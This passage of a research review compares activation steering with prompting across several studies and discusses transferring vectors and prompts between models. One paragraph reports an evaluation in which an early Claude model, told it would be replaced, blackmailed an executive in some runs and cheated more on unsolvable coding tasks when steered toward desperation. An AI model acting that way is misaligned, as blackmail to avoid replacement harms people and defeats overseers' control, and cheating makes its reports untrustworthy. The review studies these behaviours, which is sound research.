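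These percentages are the highest from a search over layers and strengths, and the effect appeared only in limited ranges of both. Each behavior had only ten test questions. The couplings were also artificial, so the experiment shows that such side effects can happen, but not how common they are in models trained normally. The result should still concern operators, because inspecting a vector would not have revealed the problem.

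### Readable or used

Researchers can often read a concept from a model's activations with a simple classifier, but the model may not rely on that concept. For example, a classifier can easily identify the language of a text, but the signal it detects could be left over from processing the input and have no influence on the language of the reply.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this with a fuller design than most. The study covers seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters and some 1.32 million generated texts. For each layer, Srivastav collected activations from thousands of translated sentence pairs, found the main directions in which they varied, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. This is the language axis, d. The experiment then had three arms. In the first, Srivastav added the axis to the activation:

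h′ = h + αΔd

Here Δ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by one typical gap. The second arm removed the axis, where μ is the average activation at that layer:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

The third added a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Both vectors acted on layer 18 of 24 with a strength of 5. The table shows the share of Chinese characters in the replies of Qwen 3.5-2B.

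| Intervention | English prompts, steering towards Chinese | Chinese prompts, steering towards English |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 0 | 0.890 |
| Language axis added | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Random vector added | 0.027 | 0.866 |
| Language axis removed at the last layer | – | 0.176 |

The first and third arms together strongly support the output claim. Moving along the axis switched the language almost completely, while moving equally far in a random direction hardly changed it. Srivastav also tested four larger models at every layer, and all four could switch language fully in both directions, although the best layers differed.

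The ablation is harder to interpret. Removing the axis in early and middle layers left the replies in Chinese, and only removing it near the end turned most of the text into English. Srivastav takes this as a sign that the model falls back on English when the axis is missing, but doesn't call the axis strictly necessary. That caution seems right, because the random vectors also pushed some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. If damage of any kind favors English, it could account for some of the ablation's effect. The random vectors don't settle this, because Srivastav matched them to the size of the steering. A better comparison would be a random change at the same layer, as large as the one the ablation made.

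In every model tested, steering worked over a wider range of settings towards English than away from it. A default towards English might also help explain this difference. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of the texts generated when steering from Chinese to English counted as successful and free of heavy repetition, compared with only 6.6% from English to Chinese. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish.

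On 200 easy science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time but lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because some replies had no usable final answer. Among the 174 replies that had one, accuracy was 92.5%. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no usable answers, a failure that counting Chinese characters alone would not detect.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

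Emotion is harder to check than language, which a program can check by counting characters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions found in emotionally neutral text, to get rid of confounds.

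Before steering, the researchers checked whether the vectors responded to meaning. They used a user's message that reported taking a dose of Tylenol and changed only the number. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm" vector less active, so the vectors can't just be detecting emotional vocabulary.

The best evidence that the model uses these directions comes from a test of preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Without steering, activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings, and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones. The researchers then added emotion vectors while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them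 by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with its rival would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed the correlation between its activation and the ratings in the unsteered model (r = 0.85). This pattern would be unlikely if the vectors were mislabelled, or if they could be read from the model but didn't affect its choices.

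Anthropic's accompanying summary of *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) also describes a fictional scenario in which an early version of Sonnet 4.5 learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. In unsteered runs, the "desperate" vector was active as the model reasoned its way to blackmail. Adding this vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, adding the "desperate" vector also increased cheating, sometimes with no trace of emotion in the text.

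"Anger" had a different effect. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage. A straight line fitted to the blackmail rate would miss this, because the rate rises and then falls while the behavior stays harmful. Steering also had side effects. *The geometry of yes* reports that reducing positive emotions made replies less sycophantic but harsher.

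Removing the desperation vector from unsteered runs would test more directly whether the model uses it naturally. If desperation contributes to blackmail in those runs, the rate should fall below 22%. Success with one vector also doesn't show that others made the same way will work. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* used the procedure to make a vector from the contrast between duty-based and consequence-based ethics. The vector shifted Mistral 7B's moral reasoning as intended but not its answers on political tests, and it had no effect on moral reasoning in Gemma 2 9B.

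Even a vector that passes such tests can have a debatable name. Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and stresses that the term doesn't imply any feeling. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions in animals reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors only adjust its output. Both sides accept that the vectors change behavior but disagree about what counts as an emotion, so more steering data of the same kind could not settle the dispute.

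## Benchmarks that set prompting against activation steering

Most tests of steering vectors compare a steered model with the same model left alone. An operator choosing a method needs to see the vector compared with a prompt that asks for the same thing, since that is the obvious alternative. To compare the two, researchers have to use the same targets and questions for both and score the replies in the same way.

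### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with activation steering on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the automatically written labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies. The researchers made or trained the steering vectors from these examples. For prompting, they had a language model turn the concept into an instruction, which they placed before the question.

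The test used ten everyday instructions per concept. An LLM judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it responded to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. *Steering LLMs?* gives an example of each. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a reminder to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5. A model steered towards China answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which got full marks for the concept but zero overall.

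Stronger steering tends to put more of the concept into replies, up to a point, but it makes them less relevant. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. Prompting had no strength setting to tune, so this procedure, if anything, favored the vectors.

| Method | What it changes | Mean score (0 to 2) |
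|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained edit | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Weights, through small trained additions | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one direction found by subtraction | 0.239 |
| SAE | Activations, along one feature | 0.165 |

Difference in means is the subtraction used in CAA, here averaged over all tokens in the replies. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. The lowest nonzero score is 1, so a mean of 0.165 implies that at least five in six SAE replies scored zero. Prompting also gained much more from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means stayed at 0.24.

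The benchmark also tests whether each method can detect its concept in a text. The score is the probability that a method gives a higher reading to a passage with the concept than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Difference in means scored 0.942, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) 0.940, and a prompted model 0.929. In the steering test, however, the probe's direction scored only 0.098, below even the SAE features.

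### Better labels or better interventions

*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, partly rebuts the SAE result. It uses tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums as labels. For several of those forums, SAE features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, which had scored roughly 0.6 on that model in AxBench, though they still trailed prompting. The same approach failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

The rebuttal used different concepts, features and layers from AxBench, clamped the features instead of adding them, and used 20 instructions per feature to choose and test a strength. It presents tuning the strength for each feature as an improvement on AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already tuned it separately for each concept, so this tuning can't explain the higher scores.

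One part of the rebuttal helps to narrow down the cause. The researchers drew 100 features at random, kept their original labels and tested them with the new procedure. The scores were close to those in AxBench, which suggests that most of the gain came from the choice of features and labels. Two more comparisons help to separate these:

- The selected features steered better than random ones even when the researchers judged both by their old automated labels. Some of the gain therefore came from picking features that are easier to steer with, whatever their names.
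- Prompting also scored higher with the new tags. "Baseball" is an easier target than many of the automated labels, which often describe a particular kind of token, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

The selected features scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept score, and the remaining gap was mostly in the overall score. So turning up a feature with a suitable label usually brings in the concept, but it also makes the text less fluent or less relevant, which better labels can't fix. *Steering LLMs?* calls feature steering "controlled damage" and describes it as more useful for research than for production.

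Better labels also help less when the concept is chosen in advance. In one variant, Wu and colleagues kept each concept and searched the dictionary for the feature that best detected it. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The rebuttal could drop any tag that had no good feature, whereas AxBench had to include all 500 concepts. An operator's situation is closer to AxBench's, because the operator starts with a concept that the dictionary may not contain. A useful follow-up would fix a list of simple topics in advance and count every topic without a working feature as a failure.

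The judge may have been too strict with some features. When a "cavalry" feature made the model write about a horse, the judge scored the concept zero. Such cases would lower the SAE scores in both experiments, but *Steering LLMs?* includes only a small trial with students, which found no clear bias between methods.

### Broad aims and exact words

If the choice of concepts matters this much, a benchmark should vary it deliberately. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, which sets targets at three levels of detail. For example, the model should express autonomy at the first level, do so by describing its decisions as its own at the second, and include the word "self-authored" at the third. Each of three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) has eight targets per level. An LLM judge scores the same three qualities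 as in AxBench, but from 0 to 4.

On Gemma 2 9B, prompting had an overall harmonic mean of 3.10 without examples and 3.12 with three examples. Xu and colleagues report average scores for the difference-in-means method of 2.76 on broad aims and 0.07 on exact wording. These difference-in-means averages include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, which the overall prompting scores exclude. The table uses only the three main domains for every method. RePS trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

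| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

On broad aims, the simple vector did as well as the prompt overall, expressing the target more strongly but following the user's question less well. On exact wording, it did no better than the unsteered model. Of the three models, Gemma was the most favorable to the vector. On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the vector was slightly behind a plain prompt on broad aims and clearly behind a prompt with three examples. On reasoning patterns, it trailed badly even on Gemma, scoring 2.04 compared with 3.08 on broad aims.

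Xu and colleagues chose each steering strength on separate validation questions. For 18 of the 24 exact-wording targets they chose 1, the lowest strength they selected for this method anywhere. Presumably the vector didn't make the model use the required word at any strength, so the search picked the strength that did the least harm. This could happen if averaging over whole answers weakens the signal from a word that appears only once in each. A prompt contains the word, so the model can copy it when it fits. RePS does much better than subtraction here, so part of the problem is how researchers make the vector.

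These results also help reconcile the AxBench scores with the rebuttal. Many of AxBench's concepts are narrow, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly why prompting did so well on it. The rebuttal's forum tags are mostly broad topics, on which vectors work best.

### Copying what a prompt does

A prompt also changes activations, since an instruction affects how the model processes every token of the reply. Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argued that prompts and steering vectors both shift a model's belief in a hidden concept. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte measured the change a prompt makes to activations and trained a vector to reproduce it.

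They first let the model answer with an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic. Then they ran the same answer through the model again without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each token i:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

An ordinary steering vector assumes that this difference is the same at every token. In fact, it was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. Sentence markers tended to have large differences, as did points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

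h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α · λ(hᵢ) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The vector v, the weights w and the number b come from training. If w · h + b is 2 at the start of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word, the strength is 2α at the first token and zero at the second. This method is called Prompt Steering Replacement. One version acts at a single layer, and the other has a separate vector and weights at every layer. The table shows results for the method when trained to match the prompted activations.

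| Test | Prompt | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 (0 to 2) | 1.075 | 0.900 | 1.120 |
| Personality traits, Llama 3.1 8B (0 to 100) | 95.7 | 74.7 | 96.4 |
| Personality traits, Qwen2.5 7B (0 to 100) | 71.6 | 60.9 | 83.9 |
| Format instructions, Gemma 2 9B (% followed) | 85.7 | 47.5 | 71.3 |

The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the vectors' scores come from settings where the text was as coherent as with the prompt. The all-layer version matched or beat prompting on AxBench and on the traits, while the single-layer version trailed it in every row. Vectors trained to imitate prompting can outdo it because of how Heyman and Vandeputte chose the training examples. For the traits, they kept only coherent answers in which the prompt had worked, and for AxBench they used a stronger model's answers.

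Format instructions were harder. Training the all-layer method to make the prompted answers more probable, rather than to match the activations, raised its score only to 71.9%, with less coherent text. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which can't be passed to a vector trained for "several sections". With those instructions excluded, the best steering result on Gemma 2 9B was 78.7%, still below the prompt's 85.4%, although the all-layer method beat prompting on the three other models.

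On AxBench, most of the method's improvement came from imitating the prompt rather than from the token-specific strengths that its name emphasizes. A single-layer vector with the same strength at every token scored 0.903 on the larger Gemma when trained to imitate the prompt, slightly more than the token-specific version, whereas difference in means scored 0.322. Token-specific strengths mattered much more for format instructions. With the second training objective, Gemma 2 9B followed 13.4% of these instructions when steered with a constant vector at one layer, and 66.1% when steered with a vector with token-specific strengths.

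An operator can combine prompting and steering. With a prompt alone, Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of format instructions. Adding the single-layer replacement raised this to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. The smaller models improved too, but their text became less coherent.

### Steering only at the start

Prompting and steering also differ in when they act. A prompt comes before the reply, whereas most steering methods change the activations at every token of the reply. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested what happens when steering stops early. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four.

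They first asked whether changing an existing token could have the same effect as adding a prompt token. An attention head (one of several parallel units in each attention step) gives every earlier token j a weight aⱼ, takes some information uⱼ from it, and outputs the weighted average:

output = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

Suppose the last token of the question has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and an added prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Together they contribute a total weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20. Steering the last token to a weight of 4 and a value of 5 contributes the same amounts, so the head's output is identical without the prompt token. Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector with this effect exists if some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value.

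The proof covers one attention head and holds the rest of the computation fixed. As later tokens attend to the context differently, the match becomes less exact, and longer prompts are generally harder to match. The proof also requires a vector built for each prompt and context. The ordinary vectors used in the experiments point only partly in the same direction as that vector, so the proof motivates Prefix Steering but doesn't guarantee that it works.

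Zhu and Zhu tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks were about safety, sentiment and politeness, and two were about the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem. They also measured how well the models still answered general knowledge or mathematics questions. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control achieved by steering throughout the response, and it reduced accuracy less. Steering at the very beginning still affected how the model presented its final answer after it had reasoned through the problem. Zhu and Zhu don't know whether this happens because the activations stay changed or because the early words shape the later ones. In one refusal, the first word after steering was "Sorry", which might have been enough on its own to lead the model to write the rest of the refusal.

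How steering compared with prompting depended on the task. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering gave more control over safety and over writing the final answer in plain text. The two format tasks use the same problems, which makes them useful to compare. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency. This explanation fits formatting better than safety, because training usually encourages models to refuse harmful requests.

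### Whether prompting is a fair opponent

*Steering LLMs?* raises an objection that applies to all of these comparisons. Prompting may be an unfair baseline because developers train models specifically to follow instructions, and a vector computed from 144 examples has to compete with that training.

The objection hardly matters to an operator. The developer has already paid for the training, so if a sentence in the prompt works better than a vector, the operator should use the sentence. The objection matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a direction represents baseball. Losing to a prompt is little evidence about that, because the direction could be correctly labelled and still be a clumsy way to control the model.

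Some of the evidence supports the objection. Prompting worked much better in the larger Gemma than in the smaller one, while difference in means did not, as we would expect if larger models follow instructions better. If that trend continues, simple vectors would do even worse against prompts in today's frontier models, where outside researchers usually can't change the activations. The plain-text answers also suggest that prompting loses some of its advantage when an instruction conflicts with a model's usual behavior.

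But instruction training doesn't explain all of the gap. In AxBench, difference in means also scored far below ReFT-r1, which learned from the same examples and also steers along a single direction. The all-layer replacement matched prompting in a model that had the same instruction training. Difference in means seems to be a weak way to find a steering vector, whatever it is compared with.

It's also hard to say what a fair comparison would be, because vectors benefit from instruction training too. Prompt Steering Replacement learns from a prompt's effect, so it needs a model that responds to prompts. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the best vectors came from just after the model had read an instruction. One way to reduce the advantage would be to repeat AxBench on models before their instruction training, with examples in the prompt instead of commands. If prompts still won by as much,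 the objection would be much weaker.

Equal AxBench scores show that a vector and a prompt both control the output, but the two may do so differently. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations in Llama 3.2 3B, using the sycophancy prompts. A vector added at a single layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, and later layers brought them only part of the way back. With all-layer steering, the activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by a second prompt with an equivalent instruction. All-layer steering is therefore a better candidate than single-layer steering for studying how prompts work.

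## Replications across models and attempts to transfer an intervention

The benchmarks that compared prompts with vectors used only a few models, most of them versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Whether their results hold for other models depends on what a researcher wants to transfer. It could be an *artifact* (the text of a prompt or the numbers in a vector), a *recipe* (the procedure that produced the artifact, which can be rerun on another model), or a *law* (a relation that holds across models even though each needs its own artifact). Tan and colleagues ran the CAA recipe on both Llama and Qwen without transferring an artifact, and the datasets that were easy to steer were largely the same for both models. That pattern could be a law, but two models are little evidence for one.

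A raw vector can't move because its numbers only mean something inside one model. Activations often differ in length, as they do between Gemma 2 2B (2,304 entries) and Gemma 2 9B (3,584), but equal lengths wouldn't help either. Suppose model A stores formality in its first coordinate and length in its second, and model B does the reverse. A's formality vector, (1, 0), would make B's replies longer. Training doesn't settle which arrangement a model ends up with, because later layers only have to read the coordinates the way earlier layers wrote them. If we rotate every activation h by R, and rotate each vector w that reads it too, then

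(Rh) · (Rw) = h · w

and the model's logits stay the same, but the correct steering vector is now Rv instead of v.

Models fine-tuned from the same original are an exception, since they start with the same coordinates. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which a direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 removed misaligned behavior in other versions.

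### Three recipes on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a handful of models. The three methods did not include CAA.

DoLa compares the token probabilities at the model's last layer with those an earlier layer would give, and favors tokens whose probability rises from the earlier layer to the last. The assumption is that later layers add factual knowledge, so a late rise should point to a true answer.

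A function vector is a summary of worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers compute it by adding up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. They then add the vector at one layer while the model answers a new question with no examples in the prompt.

A task vector serves the same purpose, but it is the whole activation at one layer after the model has read the examples. Researchers overwrite the new question's activation with it.

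Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest gain, from 26% to 32%, was in Llama 1 7B, which belongs to the only model family in the original study. The largest loss, from 44% to 39%, was in Qwen 2 72B. Pythia gained three points on TruthfulQA but lost three on a test of completing news texts. The researchers reported the settings that scored best, which inflates DoLa's results.

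Some of DoLa's reported improvement also came from a scoring error. The original study added up raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favor or penalize longer answers. It reported that DoLa raised the share of probability that Llama 1 7B gave to true answers from 41% to 64%, but with the error corrected, the share rose only to 52%.

For the other two methods, the researchers used 11 simple tasks, such as antonyms, past tenses and translation. They compared each model's score using the vector with its score when given five examples in its prompt. If a model scored 80% with the examples and 72% with the vector, the vector had recovered 90% of the model's performance with examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached each level.

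| Accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The table counts combinations, so it doesn't show how many models the methods worked on. All the figures use the best layer for each combination, so someone who had to choose a layer in advance would probably do worse.

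The study also checked the assumptions behind the methods. DoLa depends on knowledge building up gradually over the layers. In the models where it failed, right and wrong answers both had low probabilities until a late layer, where both rose sharply together, so a comparison with an early layer gives little information about which is right. Function vectors depend on a few attention heads producing most of the effect. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Both kinds of vector also require a layer where the intervention has an effect, and some models had no such layer.

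Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues found no other clear pattern. Differences in the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and other design choices did not explain where the methods failed. Training after pretraining helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors. Anyone who wants to use one of these methods on a new model therefore has to test it on that model first.

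### Moving a vector with a learned map

Researchers can sometimes move a vector if they can run both models. They give the two models the same texts, record the activations a in model A and b in model B at one layer each, and look for a matrix W and an offset p that make the average of

‖Wa + p − b‖²

as small as possible. A steering vector is a difference between two average activations, so the offset cancels:

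(Wa₁ + p) − (Wa₂ + p) = W(a₁ − a₂) = Wv

The researcher then adds Wv to model B's activations. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, W has about 8.3 million entries, but the texts used to fit it can be about anything, so the same W could work for many vectors.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted such a map between these two Gemma models. A refusal vector from the small model worked about as well in the large one as a vector built there, although each point in that comparison averages only 15 samples. They also steered the large model on Tan and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, once with a transferred vector and once with its own, and the model's leanings under the two vectors correlated strongly on most tasks. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both runs used the same questions and the same model, so the leanings would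 correlate even if neither vector had any effect. Comparing the slopes would remove this problem.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped vectors between the same two models to change the language of the reply. The transferred vectors worked on average, but they did as well as the model's own vectors for some languages and almost nothing for others. They tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well.

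Some loss is unavoidable when moving to a larger model, because a map from 2,304 dimensions can reach only a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger model's 3,584-dimensional space. Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings.

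*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on larger models that can call tools, such as a function that edits records. The researchers found a direction associated with harmful tool calls in a small model, used only harmless inputs to map it into a larger model from the same family, and subtracted it there. Harmful calls fell by 35 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 8 points in Ministral 3 14B. Qwen3.5-27B made no harmful calls while the researchers were choosing how strongly to subtract the direction, so there was nothing to reduce. Accuracy on legitimate tool use never fell by more than 3 points, and random vectors of the same size had little effect.

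Estimates of the Llama reduction range from 12 to 39 points, depending on the LLM judge. Directions moved into the larger model had no consistent advantage over directions found in it. They could still be useful when the larger model misbehaves too rarely to provide examples, but the researchers needed its activations to fit the map and its responses to choose the steering strength.

All of these maps connect models from one family. Results across families are less encouraging. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) moved vectors from Gemma to Llama, and the type of map made a large difference. It reports that vectors moved with a map restricted to rotations and reflections had much of the effect of Llama's own vectors, while those moved with ordinary linear regression had weaker and less consistent effects.

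Syed used regression and added controls that show why an effect on output isn't enough. He fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, and they then often put code in replies to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own "misalignment" direction reduced the number of such replies by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random vectors of the same length changed the count by at most two.

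Syed then mapped each direction into the other three models, which gave 12 combinations. Six of them reduced the count, by 13 to 46 replies. In all six, a control vector of the same length, either random or at right angles to the moved one, produced at least half of the reduction. The output claim holds for these six, but the concept claim doesn't, because the moved direction had no special role. Random vectors had done almost nothing in the same receiving models in the earlier test, so the moved vectors were probably much longer. A long enough vector in almost any direction may stop a model from writing code.

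### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt is easier to move because any model can read it. The question is how much of its benefit survives, and the answer depends on the comparison. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, compare the moved prompt with the best prompt they could find for the new model:

gap = accuracy with the old model's best prompt − accuracy with the new model's best prompt

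The table gives their results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Prompt tuned on | Model that used it | Moved prompt | Model's own best prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7% | 79.5% | −10.8 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.3% | 98.4% | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 97.0% | 99.4% | −2.4 |

If the new model's own prompt really is the best one, this gap can never be positive. It also doesn't show whether the moved prompt is better than an ordinary one. If a model scores 60% with an ordinary prompt, 66% with a moved one and 72% with its own, the gap is minus six points, even though the moved prompt scores six points higher than the ordinary one.

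Studies that compare transferred prompts with a plain prompt find larger benefits from transfer. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually beat the initial prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 as well, but the gains were generally smaller than on DeepSeek, and in a few cases the tuned prompt did worse than the initial one. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) transferred prompts for solving chess puzzles between 49 pairs of models. Average accuracy rose for 31 pairs, fell for 16 and didn't change for two. A prompt from a weaker model can also help a stronger one, as when one raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

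A prompt's content seems to transfer between models better than its form. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transferred reliably, while output schemas and provider-specific formatting needed adapting. This fits Sclar and colleagues' finding that a layout's score on one model only weakly predicts its score on another. This difference between content and form may also explain why Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *S2LPP*, could use a small model to choose prompt templates for a larger one, if those templates differed more in wording than in layout.

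Shortening a prompt for one model can make it less likely to work on others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts to the minimum that worked on one model, then tested the shortened prompts on five others. Most still worked, but one made for Qwen2.5 32B failed on all five. Deleting everything that makes no difference to one model may remove text that is necessary for the prompt to work on another.

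### Keeping the prompt when the model changes

Operators often have to move a prompt to a new model because the provider replaces the old one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested the same two prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones. One prompt asked for the grade directly, and the other had the model check the passage against a list of questions.

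Newer versions were not consistently better. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56% to 36% with the direct prompt but rose from 39% to 45% with the list of questions. Llama improved with every version under both prompts. With the list of questions, Qwen's agreement with the human grades fell from 48% to 15% in one update and rose to 56% in the next. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models differed by less than 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain changes this large.

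A model can also make new mistakes even when its average score improves. With the direct prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's grades matched people's grades more often than version 3.1's did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) suggests looking for such losses among requirements the prompt leaves unstated. Across updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, 22.9% of the cases got worse, and large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, one update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. An operator can guard against this by stating the requirement, but the models followed each stated requirement less reliably as the list grew.

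Adapting a prompt to a new model doesn't always improve results. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe having to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. With the old prompt, several candidate models answered more questions correctly than Haiku had. For one of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, they also tried five adapted prompts, two written by hand and three produced by automatic tools. None was clearly better than the original on both the company's own questions and a public test set. Two of the automatic prompts gained 7 to 8 points on the company's questions but nothing on the public set, and another lost about 3 points on the public set.

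Output format was again the exception. Two open OpenAI models could not keep to the XML format the product needs, and Qwen3 32B managed it only after the team added examples to the prompt.

Casey and colleagues' result is compatible with the losses in *PromptBridge* because the studies made different comparisons. A new model can outperform the old one on the same prompt and still fall short of its own best. The prompts also differed. The Haiku prompt was mainly an instruction about content, to answer from the supplied sources, while Wang and colleagues' prompts came from an automatic search for whatever raised one model's score, which can pick up quirks that other models don't share.

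The main burden is repeated labor. Casey and colleagues have had to migrate roughly every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at the software company Tursio took a couple of months, and that a fixed set of tests and a prompting guide cut this to a couple of weeks. Automatic translation of prompts can reduce the work further. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that its method matched expert-written prompts with 97% less manual iteration. Many developers skip the work. In *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, only 8% of the code changes that replaced a retired model also changed a prompt.

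### Models that outsiders can't open

Most of the vector experiments described so far used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama models are not what most people use. The experiments used open models because adding a vector requires access to a model's activations. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes a field split between frontier laboratories, which study their own models in private, and academic groups, which study small open models and hope that the findings generalize.

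With a closed model, an outsider can't use a moved vector, because fitting the map requires the model's activations. Only the developer can rerun a recipe, as Anthropic did with emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody else can check the result directly. That leaves outsiders with laws, the third level of transfer. If a relation held across many open models of different sizes and families, it would be reasonable to expect it in a closed one, but Da Silva and colleagues' results show that this expectation is risky when the evidence comes from two or three models. Prompts, however, can be tested by anyone with access to the model.

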